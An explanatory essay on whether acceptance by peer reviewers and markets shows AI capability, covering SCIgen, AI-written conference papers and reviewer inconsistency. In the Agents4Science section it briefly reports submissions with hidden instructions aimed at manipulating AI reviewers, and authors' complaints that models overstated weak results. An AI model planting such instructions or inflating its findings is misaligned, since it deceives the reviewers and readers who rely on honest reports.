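# Acceptance by Real Audiences as Evidence of AI Capability, and How It Misleads

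## What does it mean to treat acceptance as evidence of AI capability?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce research papers, songs, novels and apps that compete for acceptance in the same conferences, charts, publishing houses and stores as human work. When one of these works is accepted, the system's makers or the press often present that as proof of ability. They conclude that AI can do research because reviewers accepted a paper it wrote, or that it can write hits because its song topped a chart. In general, they infer that a system can do a kind of work because someone accepted an example of it. Forecasters relied on this reasoning before such works existed, and it has real merits. It has also failed in a notorious case, in which publishers printed more than 200 computer-science papers by a program with no understanding of the subject.

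Gatekeeper acceptance is a decision by a reviewer, editor, publisher, store or maintainer (someone who looks after a shared software project) to let a work in, such as a conference accepting a paper. Market acceptance is the public buying, streaming, downloading or reading a work, and a chart position often sums it up. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that an AI-generated Afrobeats track pushed the singer Tyla off first place on Billboard's Afrobeats chart in May 2026, some months after the AI act Breaking Rust had charted. Capability means what a system can do reliably under stated conditions. For example, a chess program has a capability if it beats masters in nine games out of ten at a set time limit, but not merely because it beat one master once.

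The remaining terms describe the works that a submission competes with. If a conference receives 1,000 papers, those papers are its submission pool, and if it accepts 240 of them, its acceptance rate is 24 per cent. The base rate is the share of all works in the pool, accepted or not, that have a given quality. If 200 of the 1,000 papers are sound, meaning that their evidence supports their claims, the base rate of soundness is 20 per cent.

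How strongly an acceptance suggests that a paper is sound depends on how much more likely reviewers are to accept a sound paper than an unsound one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 submitted papers are sound, and reviewers accept 60 per cent of the sound papers and 15 per cent of the unsound ones. They accept 120 of each, so acceptance raises the chance that a given paper is sound from 20 to 50 per cent. In terms of odds, the paper starts at 1 to 4, and multiplying by the ratio of the two acceptance rates (60 divided by 15, or 4) gives even odds. A conference that picked 240 of these papers at random would have the same overall acceptance rate, but its ratio would be 1, and its accepted papers would on average be no better than the rejected ones.

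### The case for acceptance as a measure

The usual alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but their answers can end up in a system's training data, and the system may then recall them instead of solving the problems. A conference has no answer key to memorise, because each submission is new and gets its own review.

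The judges also have a stake in judging well, since an editor who buys a bad novel loses money and some reputation. If they don't know that a machine made the work, neither hostility to AI nor enthusiasm for it can sway them. Human authors face the same bar, so a pass is easier to interpret than a score of 83 on a little-known test. An accepted paper is also at least some evidence that the system managed to pick a problem, run the experiment and write up the result. A system that answers questions about statistics well may still be unable to do all of this.

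Experts have reasoned this way for years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed AI researchers on when machines would reach various milestones, several of which came from markets and gatekeepers. One was a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40", another a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list, and a third a school history essay that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. The median forecasts were about 11 years for the song, 33 for the best-seller and just under 10 for the essay. The words "good enough" make the song milestone a level of quality, with the chart as the measure. But a song can be that good and never chart, or chart for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

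Sakana AI, the Tokyo company whose AI Scientist-v2 wrote a paper that passed human review at a machine-learning workshop, has stated the view more recently. It calls blind review the "Turing Test" of science and "the ultimate test". In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The comparison is apt in that a reviewer also has only the words to go on, but it is loose because Turing's judge can keep asking questions until the machine slips, whereas a reviewer mostly reads a finished document and decides whether to accept it. Sakana AI does not treat the pass as proof of general competence, and in the same announcement it lists naive ideas, weak methodological rigour and inaccurate citations among the system's faults.

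Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that acceptance told people so much about human authors because papers were hard to write. A plausible paper used to require expertise, data and a good deal of time, which kept out much of the unreliable material before any reviewer saw it. Reviewers could therefore take some things on trust. AI has reduced the effort of writing far more than the effort of checking, so reviewers have less reason for that trust. Ma notes that people often read AI Scientist-v2's success as a milestone in capability, but prefers to read it as a sign that checking is now the bottleneck. The two readings seem compatible, since a system can become much better at writing papers while acceptance becomes weaker evidence of that improvement.

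### SCIgen

Software could produce plausible-looking papers with little effort before the current AI systems existed. In 2005 three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, wrote SCIgen, a program that generates random computer-science papers with graphs, figures and citations. MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen* page gives the aim as "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence". According to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*, the work took them a week or two between class projects and grew out of a school-essay generator at SparkNotes, the online study guide Krohn had co-founded.

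SCIgen runs on a context-free grammar, which is a list of rules for replacing placeholders with words or further placeholders. The program starts from a single symbol that stands for the whole paper, replaces it with a sequence of sections, replaces each section with sentence frames, and fills the gaps in the frames at random until only words remain. Labbé, Labbé and Portet illustrate this in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature* with a toy grammar that imitates Churchill's wartime speech. Its basic frame is "We shall V in the W", where V can be any of six verbs, including fight, sing and dig, and W can be any of six places, including seas, streets and hills. That frame alone yields 36 clauses, and other rules chain clauses together into speeches whose length depends on chance.

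SCIgen does the same on a larger scale, filling frames that people wrote by hand with computing jargon. One result includes the words "we confirm the appropriate unification of 128-bit architectures and checksums". The sentence is grammatical and uses the field's vocabulary, but it means nothing. Labbé and his co-authors remark that "the computer does not write" but follows a structure and draws ready-made pieces from various sets.

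The students sent two of these papers to the World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics, whose bulk e-mails had annoyed them. It accepted "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy" and rejected the other, as MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade* reported at the time. The conference took "Rooter" as a "non-reviewed" paper, although people often retell this as the story of a machine that fooled peer reviewers. Nagib Callaos, an organiser, explained in a Reuters story, which the Canadian academic society SAFS republished, that the reviewers had missed the deadline for comments and that refusing the paper for that reason might have been unfair. According to the Sun Journal, the reviewers had caught several bogus submissions that year but gave no formal feedback on this one. The students owed a fee of $390 to attend and have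 the paper printed, which may have given the conference a reason to accept it.

So nobody certified "Rooter" as good work. SCIgen generated both papers by the same method, and both were meaningless. The conference still accepted one and rejected the other, so neither decision measured what SCIgen could do.

The later cases are harder to excuse because the venues claimed to review what they printed. Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, searched published papers for SCIgen's characteristic vocabulary. *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature* showed that fakes had entered subscription databases, which customers pay for and generally trust, as well as free services such as Google Scholar. On 11 February 2014 the publisher Springer learned of 16 SCIgen papers in its conference proceedings. According to its statement *Update on SCIgen-generated papers in conference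 proceedings* (2014), it first promised to delete them, then marked them as retracted so that a notice would stand in their place. Labbé found more than 100 others at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large professional body that publishes proceedings. Business Standard's *Science publisher fooled by gibberish papers*, an AFP report, says the papers were submitted between 2008 and 2013. IEEE said that some papers might not have met its quality standards, removed them, and gave no further details. In all, the two publishers withdrew more than 120 papers.

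After those withdrawals, a search reported in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. The publishers had formally retracted 12 and quietly removed 34, but the other 197 were still available without any warning, some of them for sale. IOP Publishing retracted five computer-generated papers in 2021, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence that they were computer* (2021). By early 2025, the tally of SCIgen papers had passed 280, according to a Brewminate article about the software that screens for them.

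The same search put the prevalence of SCIgen papers at 75 per million papers in information and computing sciences, or about one in 13,000. Nobody knows how many SCIgen papers people submitted, so we can't infer from this low rate how often reviewers stopped them. Reviewers could have stopped anywhere from almost none, if people submitted 300, to almost all, if people submitted tens of thousands.

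The SCIgen papers were also easy to recognise. Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy (2010), in *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text*, built a classifier from three simple word counts: how often words from the title and abstract recur in the body, how much of the text consists of its ten most common words, and how often words from the reference list appear in the text. They tested it on 100 SCIgen papers and 100 human ones. It caught every fake and wrongly flagged two human papers, one of them by Peter Scholze, who later won the Fields Medal in mathematics. Like SCIgen, the classifier worked without any understanding of the text. Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy wrote that SCIgen's acceptance in 2005 "was not due to breakthroughs in artificial intelligence", and that its papers pass for real only until someone who knows the field tries to understand them. Presumably no such person tried to at the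 venues that published them.

Some people used SCIgen to raise citation counts as well as to add a line to their CVs. They edited the bibliographies of some of the 243 papers to cite genuine articles, so whoever wrote those articles gained citations. Labbé had shown in 2010 how well this could work. He generated 102 papers under the name of an invented scientist, Ike Antkare, and got Google Scholar to index them. For a time Antkare ranked 21st among the world's most-cited scientists, ahead of Einstein at 36th.

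None of this is evidence against later systems. SCIgen shows that a venue can accept work produced without any ability. The same venue would also accept excellent work, and we would learn just as little about that work from its acceptance.

### What to ask of any acceptance

The SCIgen affair suggests three questions. The first is what the judge checked. Ma distinguishes a paper's novelty, its significance and its validity, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims. A reviewer can form a first opinion on novelty and significance from the abstract and a general sense of the field. Judging validity takes longer because the reviewer has to trace the argument through the methods and data. An acceptance supports a claim only about the qualities the judge examined, and the judge examined none of them in "Rooter".

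Interpreting an acceptance also requires knowing how many attempts were made. The students reported that they sent two papers, so we know they had one success in two attempts. For the papers found in the databases, only the successes are on record, so we can't calculate a success rate. Capability means doing something reliably, so the evidence for it should include the number of failures, counting drafts that someone threw away before submitting anything.

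Finally, acceptance doesn't show which parts of the work were done by the AI and which by people. A person may choose the topic, pick the best of fifty drafts, repair the weak passages or pay for the promotion, and the audience accepts the combined result. The division is unusually clear with SCIgen. The three students wrote the sentence frames, the order of the sections and the list of jargon, and the program chose the word for each gap.

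## What happened when AI-written papers went through peer review?

In 2025 two companies sent papers by their AI systems to human reviewers and announced that the papers had passed. One paper, by the AI Scientist-v2, scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop that accepted about 70 per cent of its submissions. The other, by Intology's system Zochi, was accepted to the main programme of a conference that took about 20 per cent. Unlike SCIgen, both systems ran real experiments and wrote up what they found. People did part of the work in both cases, though, and they did more work on the paper itself for the more selective venue. Several conferences have since invited papers with declared AI authors, and some of their organisers have counted the rejected papers as well as the accepted ones.

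### The AI Scientist-v2 at an ICLR workshop

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, Nature, March 2026) gave the full account of the experiment about a year after the result became known. The system chains together existing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. From a broad topic, it proposes research ideas, each with a title, a rationale and a plan for experiments. It searches the literature and drops any idea too close to published work.

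Then it writes code and runs it. If the code crashes, or if a model that inspects the graphs finds a fault such as a missing legend, the system labels that attempt buggy and may try to repair it. It builds on the most promising of the other attempts, so the experiments form a tree. The search has four stages: a basic working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to see which ones matter. Finally, the system writes the paper from its notes and graphs and looks up works to cite. One run takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

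The team submitted papers to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading machine learning conferences. The workshop welcomes negative results, such as studies of promising methods that failed. ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia all agreed to the experiment. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were written by an AI, but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might be. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team submitted only three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers. The team had also decided in advance to withdraw all three, whatever the reviewers thought, because the field had no agreed rules on publishing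 such work.

The three papers came out of a much larger number of attempts. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a longer version of the Nature article by the same team, list them:

| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 | 8 | 24 | Scores of 6, 7 and 6 |
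| Label-noise calibration | (same 25) | 6 | 7 | Below the bar |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the bar |

The team thus submitted three of 37 write-ups, and the successful one was the pick of 24.

People filtered the output at every stage, though nobody edited the finished papers. They kept ideas that suited the workshop and they thought current models could carry out. They discarded experiments whose code failed or did not test the stated hypothesis, then checked the drafts for missing citations, broken figures and excess length. For the pest-detection paper, they also chose the dataset and changed the instructions to steer the system towards practical fields such as agriculture and public health. Sakana AI says the team also encouraged the system to repeat the chosen experiments several times to make the results more reliable.

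Lu and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, but among many others and at a greater total cost. They seem right that the system wrote the papers. But that doesn't show it can do research reliably, because someone who wants a sound paper still has to find it among the weak ones. Here people did that, and also checked whether the code ran the tests described in the paper. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the system lacks this kind of judgement, the ability to tell whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery.

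In the successful paper, the system tried to make a neural network better at combining familiar parts in new ways by adding a training penalty for large changes from one step of a sequence to the next. In tests on made-up arithmetic expressions, the penalty did not help and sometimes hurt performance. Three reviewers scored the paper 6 (marginally above the acceptance threshold), 7 (a good paper) and 6. The average of 6.33 put it in the top 45 per cent of submissions. The other two papers fell short, so one of the three succeeded at a workshop that accepted 70 per cent of papers overall.

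The workshop never accepted the paper. The organisers normally make a final decision after seeing the scores, but they skipped that step because the team planned to withdraw the paper. They told the team they would in all likelihood have accepted it. Sakana AI concedes that the organisers could in theory still have rejected it, and says by "passing" it means an average score above the workshop's usual threshold.

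Yamada and colleagues reprint two of the reviews. One reviewer gave a 6 with a confidence rating of 2, meaning that the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. The most favourable reviewer gave the 7 and was fairly confident, but apparently misunderstood the method. That reviewer described the penalty as acting on the network's hidden state, its running memory of the sequence, when it acted on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each incoming symbol. The team noted in its own review that the paper's wording could mislead readers on this point.

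The most serious error was in the code. The system drew its training and test examples at random from the same generator without checking for duplicates, and about 57 per cent of the test set also appeared in the training set. The test therefore couldn't measure well how the network handled unfamiliar examples, and a penalty that really did improve generalisation might have shown no benefit. The negative result that the reviewers liked could be partly due to this bug, which a reviewer who read only the paper had little chance of finding. The team also found inaccurate figure captions and a basic citation error. The paper credits the LSTM, the type of network it studies, to a 2016 work by Ian Goodfellow and others, but Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997.

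The team reviewed all three papers by the standards of ICLR's main conference, which accepted 32 per cent of submissions that year, and concluded that none was good enough. They rated the successful paper a borderline accept for a workshop. The team had also built an automated reviewer, a language model that follows a leading conference's guidelines, and it too rated all three papers below the conference bar. The reviewer rated the successful paper above the bar only after the team adjusted its instructions to a workshop's standards. Yamada and colleagues advise against taking the scientific content of the system's papers at face value, and suggest treating the papers as hints for researchers to follow up.

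The workshop result may also understate what such a system can do. The AI Scientist once proposed an idea that a human team later pursued and published in the journal Physica D. The human team carried it out better, and Yamada and colleagues call the episode anecdotal, but it suggests that the system's ideas could be better than its papers. The automated reviewer also gave the system's papers higher scores when the system used newer language models. The successful paper dates from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what the same method would produce with later models.

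### Carl and Zochi

Two other companies made similar claims at about the same time. Autoscience had papers by its system Carl accepted in ICLR's 2025 Tiny Papers track, which sets lower requirements than most workshops. Sakana AI, which was competing to be first, points out that people wrote the papers' related-work sections, polished the language and edited the citations. It adds that the reviewers on average recommended rejection, and that the organisers accepted the papers anyway because the track aims to be inclusive. If so, the acceptance reflects the track's policy more than Carl's ability. R&D World reports that an improved version of Carl later wrote a full-length paper that an ICLR 2025 workshop accepted. Autoscience told the magazine that peer review "builds credibility for the automated research scientists we're building".

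Intology's claim for Zochi is much stronger because of the venue. The 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology, accepted a Zochi paper on testing the safeguards of language models into its main programme. Authors submitting to ACL first send their work to a shared reviewing service, where it gets at least three reviews and a meta-review, an overall judgement by a more senior researcher called an area chair. They can then submit the reviewed paper to the conference, whose chairs decide whether to accept it.

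According to ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2025), authors submitted 8,360 papers to the service and put 5,501 of them forward for the conference, and the chairs accepted 1,699. The official acceptance rate of 20.3 per cent is based on all 8,360 submissions. Among the papers put forward, the rate was about 31 per cent, presumably because many authors with poor reviews held theirs back. Zochi's paper received a meta-review score of 4, which Intology says placed it in the top 8.2 per cent of all submissions. The paper was therefore not a borderline acceptance, and this is a much stronger result than the AI Scientist-v2's at a workshop.

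People did the following:

- They gave Zochi its general research area.
- They made the figures, formatted the citations and fixed minor errors of writing and layout.
- They reviewed the paper internally over several rounds and verified all the results and code before submitting it.
- They wrote the replies to the reviewers by hand, without using Zochi.

Intology says that the system did everything else on its own, including choosing the specific problem, designing the method and running the experiments. It calls Zochi "the first PhD-level agent" and says that it passed peer review "independently". The figures and formatting don't seem to matter much to that claim, but checking the code and answering reviewers do, because a doctoral student would normally have to do both. The AI Scientist's team found the overlap between that system's training and test data by checking the code, and a similar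 check on Zochi's work could have caught a similar mistake before any reviewer saw the paper. Answering reviewers also tests whether an author understands the work, because the author has to defend choices and admit faults.

ICLR workshops had already accepted a preliminary version of Zochi's ACL paper. Yamada and colleagues say that people steered Zochi and drew its figures in those earlier experiments. Intology describes the later version of Zochi as far more autonomous, but it is unclear how much of the earlier steering carried over into the ACL paper. Yamada and colleagues complain that neither Carl nor Zochi is openly available, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how often people stepped in. Intology says it submitted only this paper because the work was valuable enough to merit review, but does not say how many projects it passed over.

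Still, ACL's reviewers rated the paper highly at a venue that rejects most submissions. This is good evidence that in 2025 an AI system and a few people checking its work could together produce main-conference research. If Intology's account is right, the system did most of the work. The acceptance is weaker evidence for what the system could do alone. Nobody edited the text of The AI Scientist-v2's paper, but its venue was easy to get into, so neither case combines a selective venue with a paper that people left alone.

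### Conferences for declared AI authors

Most journals and conferences forbid AI authors, and researchers often hide how they use AI, so it is hard to find out how AI-written papers do in general. James Zou of Stanford University and four colleagues therefore organised Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, which required an AI to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three language models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers, or 19 per cent of the complete submissions. This is close to ACL's rate, but the two pools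 of papers are too different for the comparison to mean much.

The AI reviewers disagreed considerably, with GPT-5 giving an average score of 2.3 and Gemini 4.2. On the 79 papers that people also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.9 points and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either left experiments unfinished or reported only the positive results. Two other submissions contained hidden instructions to manipulate the AI reviewers. The organisers detected the instructions and did not accept either paper.

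Authors also had to state how much of the work an AI had done at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data and writing. They put the AI's share at 95 per cent or more at every stage in 23.3 per cent of submissions, but in only 14.9 per cent of accepted papers. These figures imply that about 12 per cent of the almost fully automated papers were accepted, compared with about 21 per cent of the rest. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the better work had more human involvement. Chance may explain some of the gap, because it rests on only about seven accepted papers. The AI's shares are also the authors' own estimates.

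The broader category of papers in which AI did at least half the work at every stage fared about as well as average, making up 56.7 per cent of submissions and 55.3 per cent of acceptances. Papers with almost no human contribution did badly, and even a modest contribution seems to have gone with better results. People contributed most in the early stages, especially to the hypothesis and experimental design. Several authors complained that the models lacked creativity or deep knowledge of the field, and that they overstated weak results.

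The organisers also ran a program that searched the web for every cited work. It matched all the references in 111 papers, or 44 per cent, and flagged at least one in each of the others. A failed search doesn't prove that a work is invented, but many authors had themselves reported citations to works that do not exist.

Another conference allows a direct comparison with human authors. The first International Conference on AI Scientists, ICAIS 2025, took both kinds of paper and used the same platform to handle them. Three AI reviewers assessed each submission and a human expert made the final decision. *AiraXiv* (2026), a description of the platform by its developers, gives these results:

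| | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated papers | 82 | 26 | 31.7% |
| Human-written papers | 32 | 16 | 50.0% |
| All papers | 114 | 42 | 36.8% |

The developers conclude that the platform worked as a quality filter. The lower rate for AI papers fits that view, but it could also reflect bias if the experts knew which papers were AI-written. With only 32 human papers, some of the difference could again be chance. Those 32 also probably don't represent human research in general, since people with strong results can usually send them somewhere more prestigious.

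More such venues followed in 2026. CAISc 2026's *Conference For AI Scientists*, the website of an online conference scheduled for July, describes two tracks. One is for problems whose solutions a computer can check, and authors must submit such a solution with the paper. The other is for open-ended research, which AI agents review first and people afterwards. AutoResearch 2026's *Workshop on End-to-End Autonomous Scientific Research with Robot and AI Scientists*, a plan for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December, calls for AI-led papers to include their logs, code and prompts and to disclose how closely people supervised the work. Records like these would settle much of the uncertainty about Zochi. The same plan describes the AI Scientists Conference (AISC 2026) as the first venue where AI agents run the entire review process, which would mean that acceptance there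 is not evidence of what human experts think of a paper.

### Undeclared AI text in published papers

AI-written material also gets through peer review when nobody has declared it. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined every paper published in 2024 and 2025 at the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences, including workshop papers, and found that nearly 300 contain at least one hallucinated citation. Language models are known for inventing citations, so many of the authors had probably used one, though perhaps only to fill out or tidy the bibliography. The count therefore doesn't show how many papers an AI wrote. Some authors may also have added the references after review, while preparing the final version. But it's hard to believe that reviewers would have missed so many if they had routinely looked up the works cited.

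As AI-written papers have multiplied, some publishing venues have changed their rules. In October 2025 the computer-science section of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before formal review, began to require that survey articles, which summarise existing research, pass peer review elsewhere first. Ma reports that it did so because AI can now easily write papers that contain no new results. arXiv therefore depends on outside reviewers to keep out unreliable AI-written surveys, but some reviewers use AI themselves. Ma cites a report in Nature that AI had generated 21 per cent of the reviews for one major AI conference, so a paper's acceptance may be based partly on AI-generated reviews.

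## What does acceptance by peer reviewers certify?

A conference reviewer reads a paper, judges whether its argument is coherent, and recommends accepting or rejecting it. The large machine-learning conferences tell reviewers to examine the evidence but do not ask them to rerun experiments.

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) asks its 2026 reviewers to assess quality, clarity, significance and originality. Quality includes technical soundness and whether theory or experiments support the claims. For papers that are mainly proofs, correctness comes first, but reviewers are "not expected to verify every line". They should examine the core arguments closely enough to be highly confident in the results.

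The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) says that judging a paper's claims "may involve verifying proofs" or checking whether the experiments test the hypotheses, and that this is often the slowest part of reviewing. Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A 3 means that the reviewer is "fairly confident" but that "Math/other details were not carefully checked". Only a 5 means that the reviewer checked them carefully. ICML requires reviewers to read the whole body of a paper, "but not necessarily appendices and supplementary material", where authors often put full proofs and experimental details.

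Some review forms are more direct. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, asks its 2026 reviewers whether a paper contains major errors, such as an incorrect theorem. But reviewers still base their answers on reading the paper. NeurIPS and ICML both note that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce its results, so reviewers consider whether someone could repeat the work but don't repeat it themselves.

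*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) uses three hours per review as a working figure. That is enough time to read a paper and think about it, but not to repeat experiments that may have taken days. Reading alone would tend to miss the overlap between training and test data in the AI Scientist-v2's paper, because the overlap was in the code and not in the text.

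### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

If reviewers' decisions depended only on the paper, a second group of reviewers would nearly always agree with the first. NeurIPS has tested this twice by sending the same papers to two independent committees.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers into two committees at random, and split the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Authors replied to each committee separately. Four papers dropped out before the end.

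*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They again duplicated a tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, who did not know that another copy existed. The results cover the 882 duplicated papers still under review when authors received their first reviews.

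| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Accept precision | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Accept precision if both chose at random | about 24% | 22.7% |

Accept precision is the chance that, when one committee accepts a paper, the other accepts it too. If both chose at random, it would equal the acceptance rate, because their choices would be independent. In 2021 one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with 99 in common. On average, each therefore rejected 50.6 per cent of the papers that the other accepted. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) points out that the 2014 experiment also produced the figure of 50.6 per cent, but there it was the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted.

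So a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted papers, whereas random selection would have replaced about three quarters. The 2014 figure is rough because each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the share that a rerun would accept again between 38 and a little over 60 per cent. The much larger 2021 experiment gave nearly the same result.

In the 2021 results, when one committee accepted a paper, the other also accepted it 49 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the first did not accept it. This roughly threefold difference shows that the committees were responding to something real in the papers. But if we know only that one committee accepted a paper, we should expect another to be about as likely to turn it down as to accept it.

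The two committees agreed even less about higher honours. They chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or "spotlight" presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making a conference more selective would probably make its decisions more arbitrary. A spotlight for a company's AI-written paper would be more impressive than an acceptance, but a second committee would be less likely to make the same decision.

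### Why committees disagree

The 2021 chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs what the other committee had written about the 203 papers on which the two committees disagreed, and received comments on 99 of them. In 48 per cent of the responses, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45 per cent, they stood by their own committee, and in 7 per cent they thought the other committee was right. The people who responded may have been more diligent than those who didn't.

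Some disagreements arose because one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The conference normally accepted a duplicated paper if either committee liked it, but it rejected four such papers because of what the chairs considered a fatal flaw. If only the favourable committee had reviewed those four, they would presumably all have been published.

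Most of the inconsistency does not require anyone to have been careless, though. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

*score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + this reviewer's particular opinion of this paper*

A model fitted to about 6,000 review scores from 2014 split their variance into 1.28 for the paper's quality, 0.24 for the reviewer's leniency and 1.27 for the reviewer's individual opinion. "Quality" here means whatever judgement a paper's reviewers share. After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation therefore came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. A simulated conference with three reviewers per paper and the same level of subjectivity had an accept precision (the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept) of about 62 per cent, which is higher than the observed 50 per cent but within the margin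 of error. Even careful reviewers would produce much of this disagreement if they weighed novelty against rigour differently.

Even if the committees had agreed, their decisions could have been wrong. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. They therefore checked the 2014 papers' citations seven years later, as a rough measure of influence. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but detectable, at 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

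They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The evidence fits this, but accepted papers have a narrower range of scores than the whole pool, which alone tends to hide a correlation. Also, citations measure attention, and people can cite a mistaken paper heavily. Among the accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was how confident the reviewers had been in their reviews (a correlation of 0.25), perhaps because reviewers are more confident about clear papers and more people read such papers.

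### Evidence since 2021

Both experiments took place before AI-written papers became common and before submissions rose to their present level. Huang wrote in October 2026 that they were still the only direct measurements of how often a new set of reviewers would change a decision. NeurIPS planned a reviewing experiment for 2026, but it assigns reviewers to work with or without a language model and does not send papers to two committees.

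To estimate how often fresh reviewers would accept the same papers, Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a statistical model to ICLR's public first-round ratings and simulated each year's conference a second time. The rerun accepted 56 per cent of the papers accepted the first time for 2023, 52 per cent for 2026 and 47 per cent for 2027. Choosing at random would give 32 per cent. Most of the drop from 2026 to 2027 came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. The simulation accepts papers on first-round scores alone, so it leaves out the authors' replies and the reviewers' discussion.

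Huang used final scores from ICLR 2017 to 2025 to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no robust trend over the years. But this method probably overstates how consistent reviewers are. With four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9 per cent disagreement for 2021, while the real NeurIPS committees that year disagreed on 26.6 per cent of the papers that reached a decision.

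The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Arbuzov and colleagues also find no trend in final scores, and suggest that discussion makes the members of one committee agree more without necessarily improving their decisions. The 2021 experiment gives this some support, since the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely rose after discussion, from 0.575 to 0.586. Reviewing is probably no more consistent now than in 2021, and may well be less consistent.

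### Hallucinated citations

Disagreement between committees shows that acceptance is partly luck, but it doesn't show what reviewers overlook when they agree. Invented references can reveal some of these oversights, because anyone can check whether a cited work exists.

*HalluCitation Matters*, the study of the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences, examined 17,842 papers with about 740,000 references, too many to look up by hand. The researchers used software to extract references that mentioned arXiv or a conference in the field and compare their titles with large databases. This left 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers, which the researchers checked by hand. Most were false alarms, often because the software had misread the page.

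Of the 295 confirmed affected papers, 20 came from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025 the share of affected papers reached 3.7 per cent, and 105 of them were in the main programme or in Findings, a companion publication for other accepted papers. The true number is probably higher, since the search skipped references to most other kinds of work. However, the count includes references that resemble a real paper but get at least two important details wrong, such as the authors and the venue, so not every reference counted is entirely made up.

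In 2026 ACL itself checked for references to works that do not exist. According to a statement by its programme chairs, reviewers spotted many during the review process, and the conference rejected those submissions. In the final checks before publication, the chairs found more than 100 accepted papers with such references. Software flagged the references, and the chairs and senior area chairs confirmed each case. They rejected the papers, even though some authors had already made travel plans. ACL later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

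One invented reference does not prove a paper's result false. An experiment's result depends on its data and code, whereas many citations only place the work among earlier research. An invented reference is more serious when the paper relies on it for a step in its argument or a number to compare against, because that step or comparison then has no support.

Someone whose paper contains a false reference may not have used an AI. *HalluCitation Matters* gives the example of a non-existent article that had its own entry in Google Scholar. An author could easily have copied the reference from there, but couldn't have read the article.

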